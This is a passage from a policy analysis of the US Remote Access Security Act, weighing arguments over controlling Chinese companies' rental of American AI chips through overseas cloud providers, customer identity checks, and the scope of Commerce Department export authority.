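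The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association with 80 member companies, objects to the Act. In a letter to congressional leaders, ITI (2025) argued that the Act could make American companies less competitive and that Congress should at least narrow it. ITI said it was giving its members' collective opinion, not the position of any one company, so the letter isn't evidence of where a particular chipmaker or cloud provider stands.

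### Renting and owning

Supporters mostly argue that the current rules are inconsistent. The United States won't let the Chinese company Tencent buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips, yet Tencent arranged to use 15,000 of them through Datasection, a Japanese cloud provider. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) values that deal at US$1.2 billion. *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud* (2023), from the think tank CNAS, had warned that Chinese firms might commonly turn to overseas clouds if Chinese chips fell far enough behind.

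For training AI models, renting chips is much like owning them. Tan points out that some military uses, such as autonomous weapons and real-time battlefield decisions, need the chip on site, but a developer can train a model from anywhere. The customer also keeps the trained model when the rental ends.

Americans for Responsible Innovation also connects the rentals to the Chinese military. Its letter cites a Georgetown University study of thousands of the military's AI contracts, which found that nearly three quarters of the suppliers were civilian companies with no state ownership. So the military buys from the kind of company that rents chips, but the study, as the letter describes it, doesn't show that the suppliers used rented chips to train the AI they sold.

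One reply is that a company renting out chips keeps some control that it would give up by selling them. Tang and Tran (2026) note in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that cloud providers already measure usage for billing and could cut a customer off at once. American intelligence agencies may also learn something from the rentals because, as Tan explains, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad.

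That works best where Chinese companies seem to rent least. Tan thinks they probably prefer data centres in third countries because Washington has less power to gather intelligence there. Cloud providers also generally say they don't monitor what customers run. Cutting off a customer prevents future training but doesn't take back a model that is already finished.

Rentals also earn money. The research firm SemiAnalysis has tracked US$12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the November rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Providers may still recover the delayed business, and the total doesn't show how much would have gone to American companies.

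American companies have conflicting interests. Nvidia argues that broad access to American computing power ties foreign developers to American technology, though Tan reports this as Nvidia's general view, not as a position on the Act. Supporters of cloud controls respond that the same access helps Chinese AI companies catch up with American ones and take their customers.

### Would it slow Chinese AI down?

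Nobody knows how much computing power Chinese companies rent. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that it is equivalent to between 670,000 and 9 million Nvidia H100 chips. The higher figure is a ceiling, because it includes everything that King estimates is commercially available to rent. The lower figure is based on press reports of actual rentals, and King thinks the truth is probably close to it if those reports are accurate.

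Even 670,000 would add about 60% to the computing power that Chinese companies have from other sources. Losing all 670,000 would cut their total by a little over a third. King also cites a simulation by analysts at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, that produced a figure of about 1 million.

Tan questions whether individual rentals are large enough to matter. INF Tech's 2,300 chips in Jakarta were enough to adapt an advanced model but far too few to train a new one. The point is fair for INF Tech, but Tencent's deal was more than six times as large, and the contracts in Megaspeed's records suggest that Alibaba's were larger still.

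Some evidence suggests that Chinese developers struggle to replace American chips. Using Huawei's chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. In *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI judged Huawei's planned output for 2025 insufficient for training at the largest scale, because many developers shared the chips and many of the chips were defective. But SemiAnalysis also found that Chinese companies had responded to shortages by learning to get more out of the chips they had, for example by processing many users' requests together.

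ITI fears that controls push customers towards Chinese technology. It called the surge in Chinese chip production a direct reaction to American export controls. However, the Chinese government promotes domestic chips even when American ones are available. According to Tang and Tran, after Washington reopened sales of the H200, Beijing reportedly approved some imports only if the buyer also bought Chinese chips, and warned companies not to buy foreign chips unless they had to. This campaign developed despite years of legal renting, though a ban on renting might speed it up.

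Data centres in other countries could also switch to Chinese chips. Tan doesn't expect many to switch soon, because China has few chips to export. The risk is greater in the longer term, because forecasters expect the market for data centre space in Southeast Asia to grow 42% faster than elsewhere over the next five to seven years.

Tang and Tran warn that customers might move to non-American cloud companies. That wouldn't help them much under H.R. 2683, because BIS could control access to an American chip no matter who owned the data centre. To avoid the controls, customers would need a provider with no American chips, or one willing to break the rules.

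Smuggling is a more serious alternative, and Tang and Tran expect limits on renting to increase demand for it. AIAIAI.FYI reports that, by SemiAnalysis' count, restricted Nvidia chips that together need more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have already reached China. SemiAnalysis also suggests that Chinese companies may respond to the November rule by training their models in China and running them in overseas data centres. The cancelled contracts indicate that the rule has disrupted rentals, but it is too soon to tell whether it has slowed Chinese AI development.

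China could also retaliate. When the United States extended its export controls to the subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, although Tan notes that American tariffs were part of the reason. A truce suspended those restrictions for only one year. China makes 93% of the world's supply of a type of magnet that American weapons makers need.

### How much power to hand over

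Some researchers who want BIS to control rentals still think the House bill gives BIS too much power. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, warns in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that a bill drawn too broadly could give the executive branch "sweeping authority over ordinary software services". H.R. 2683 covers even the items that BIS considers too ordinary for its Commerce Control List. It also appears to cover finished programs that customers use online, which BIS had left alone since 2014.

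Those programs include AI models. IAPS describes a letter in which the Commerce Secretary told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to foreign nationals anywhere in the world. The letter relied on controls meant for military intelligence. It was unclear whether those controls covered someone who used a model online without receiving a copy, but Anthropic shut off access anyway. The House bill would give BIS clear authority over that kind of use. IAPS doesn't regard this as a reason to leave online software out, because it thinks Congress could use the bill to set limits, so officials no longer have to stretch powers designed for something else.

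The campaign groups supporting the Act have said little about how broad the new power is. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Coalition Letter* (2024), which supported the first version, called the power "narrow and targeted" and described it as covering AI chips that BIS already controlled. Americans for Responsible Innovation told senators that the Act would not "impose new controls", which is strictly true, but the Act's purpose is to let BIS impose them.

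The same letter treats the House and Senate bills as one piece of legislation, as does the endorsement in FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Neither group's support therefore shows whether it wants a power that covers all controlled technology or only cloud infrastructure.

H.R. 2683 has safeguards, since the Secretary would have to find a risk and BIS would have to write regulations. Latham & Watkins notes that those regulations could cover many technologies or only particular items, users or purposes. But the Secretary also runs the department that wants the control, and companies can't yet tell how much care they would have to take to avoid being "negligent".

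The objection that the House bill is too broad is therefore a good one, but Congress could meet it by amending the bill and still control rented chips. IAPS would keep the Senate bill's limit to items on the Commerce Control List but widen its definition of cloud infrastructure to include managed platforms, where the provider runs the machines for the customer. The Senate bill, S. 3519, currently covers a Chinese company that rents the machines themselves but not one that trains the same model on a managed platform.

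ITI wants any new rules to target specific concerns, namely computing power, quantum technology and malicious cyber activity. It saw "some improvements" in an early version of the Senate bill but wanted more precise wording. ITI wrote four months before the House passed its final text, so it may have been objecting partly to language the House dropped.

### Knowing the customer

A control on renting works only if the provider can find out who the customer is. ABC News reports that the November rule already requires this of overseas data centres that serve companies from China, Russia, Iran and some other countries. According to *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (Wise, 2026), an alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, cloud companies would need to verify customers more carefully and keep records of individual transactions if the Act became law.

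Tan describes several ways to evade such checks. A customer can rent through a shell company that hides its owners, or use a virtual private network to disguise its location. It can also split a large training run among several data centres so that no provider sees the whole run.

Dividing a job is a particular problem for rules that apply only above a certain amount of computing power. Tang and Tran report that several members of an expert working group thought the threshold might have to be ten times lower to catch a job that a customer could spread over about ten clusters. For the November rule, that would mean about 76 H100s instead of 760. BIS counts linked data centres together, but an operator that sees only a tenth of the job may not know about the rest.

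A lower threshold would affect many more people. To detect one customer using ten accounts, providers would have to compare payment details, login times and patterns of use, and most of the users they examined would be law-abiding companies and researchers. Other members of the working group replied that training the most advanced models takes far more computing power than ordinary research, so a high threshold could leave most users unaffected. But a customer could stay below a high threshold by splitting the work among several accounts.

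Technology that tracks chips doesn't solve this problem. Nvidia has developed software that can report which country some of its chips are in, which might expose smuggling. But a rented chip is where it is supposed to be, and knowing its location doesn't reveal who is using it.

Checks also cost money, and providers have little commercial reason to look hard for problems with a paying customer. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, makes a similar point about the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, observing that cloud companies follow "economic logic, not national security priorities" when they choose where to build. American cloud companies also resisted an earlier order to check customers' identities, which was aimed at hackers renting American servers, according to The Record's *Know-your-customer executive order facing stiff opposition from cloud industry*.

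BIS would have to supervise all this. Tan cites findings by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that BIS already struggles to enforce its hardware controls. ITI wants Congress to fund BIS properly before making sweeping changes to export controls, and supported a proposed budget increase of US$122 million. BIS's limited capacity is a reason to pay for more staff whether or not the Act passes, because the November rule has already added to its work.

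Identity checks would be useful even if BIS never blocked a rental. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without such checks the government can't know how China is using rented chips. King's enormous range suggests that this is right.

### The Cloud Security Act

A lighter proposal, the Cloud Security Act, aims to get that information. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and John Moolenaar, a cosponsor of H.R. 2683, introduced it on 26 June 2026. Existing law generally bars cloud companies from giving the government their customers' content or records, so a provider that suspects a Chinese customer of misusing its service takes a legal risk by reporting it. The bill would let providers report such suspicions to Commerce voluntarily, according to the Office of Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026).

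The bill's sponsors describe it in different ways. Gottheimer said it would give companies "the legal clarity they need" to report, while Moolenaar said in the same announcement that it would "require" them to verify who their users are. Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026) supports Moolenaar's description, reporting that the text would require American cloud companies to check whether certain foreign customers were using data centres in the United States to train AI models. Both descriptions could be correct if the bill makes the checks compulsory and the reporting optional.

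The reporting bill deals with American providers, so it might reveal a Chinese company renting chips in Virginia, which the November rule doesn't appear to cover, but not one renting from a Malaysian operator. A report would not give Commerce any new power to stop the rental. Commerce would still need the Act for that, so the two bills would work better together than as alternatives.

### A power that may go unused

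Passing the Act would not guarantee that BIS used it. In endorsing the Act, FDD Action asserts that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when a Chinese company trains a model on rented chips. But Tan notes that BIS could already have set conditions on remote use when it licensed chip exports, and that it generally did not do so for years under both Biden and Trump. So the gap in controls was partly a choice, and a new power would not have changed the minds of officials who preferred to leave rentals unregulated.

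Tan sees some sense in that restraint, because the United States can cut off Chinese renters by surprise only once, and doing it early would give up a threat that might be more useful later. The Act could strengthen the threat even if BIS never wrote a regulation, because Beijing would know that BIS could write one. On this view, leaving the decision to the administration is an advantage.

But an administration may hold back for other reasons, as Trump suggested Commerce might have done over Megaspeed. The November rule came four days after Jensen Huang's resignation, and BIS did not write it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

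The rule shows that an administration can act without an order from Congress. In the House Select Committee on China's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), Moolenaar welcomed it as "an important step". But the rule came more than three years after CNAS described the gap, and nothing in the Act would have sped it up. Members of Congress who want more say over the timing could draw on Senate proposals, mentioned by ABC News, that would let Congress review licences for selling advanced chips to China or have Commerce track where the chips go.
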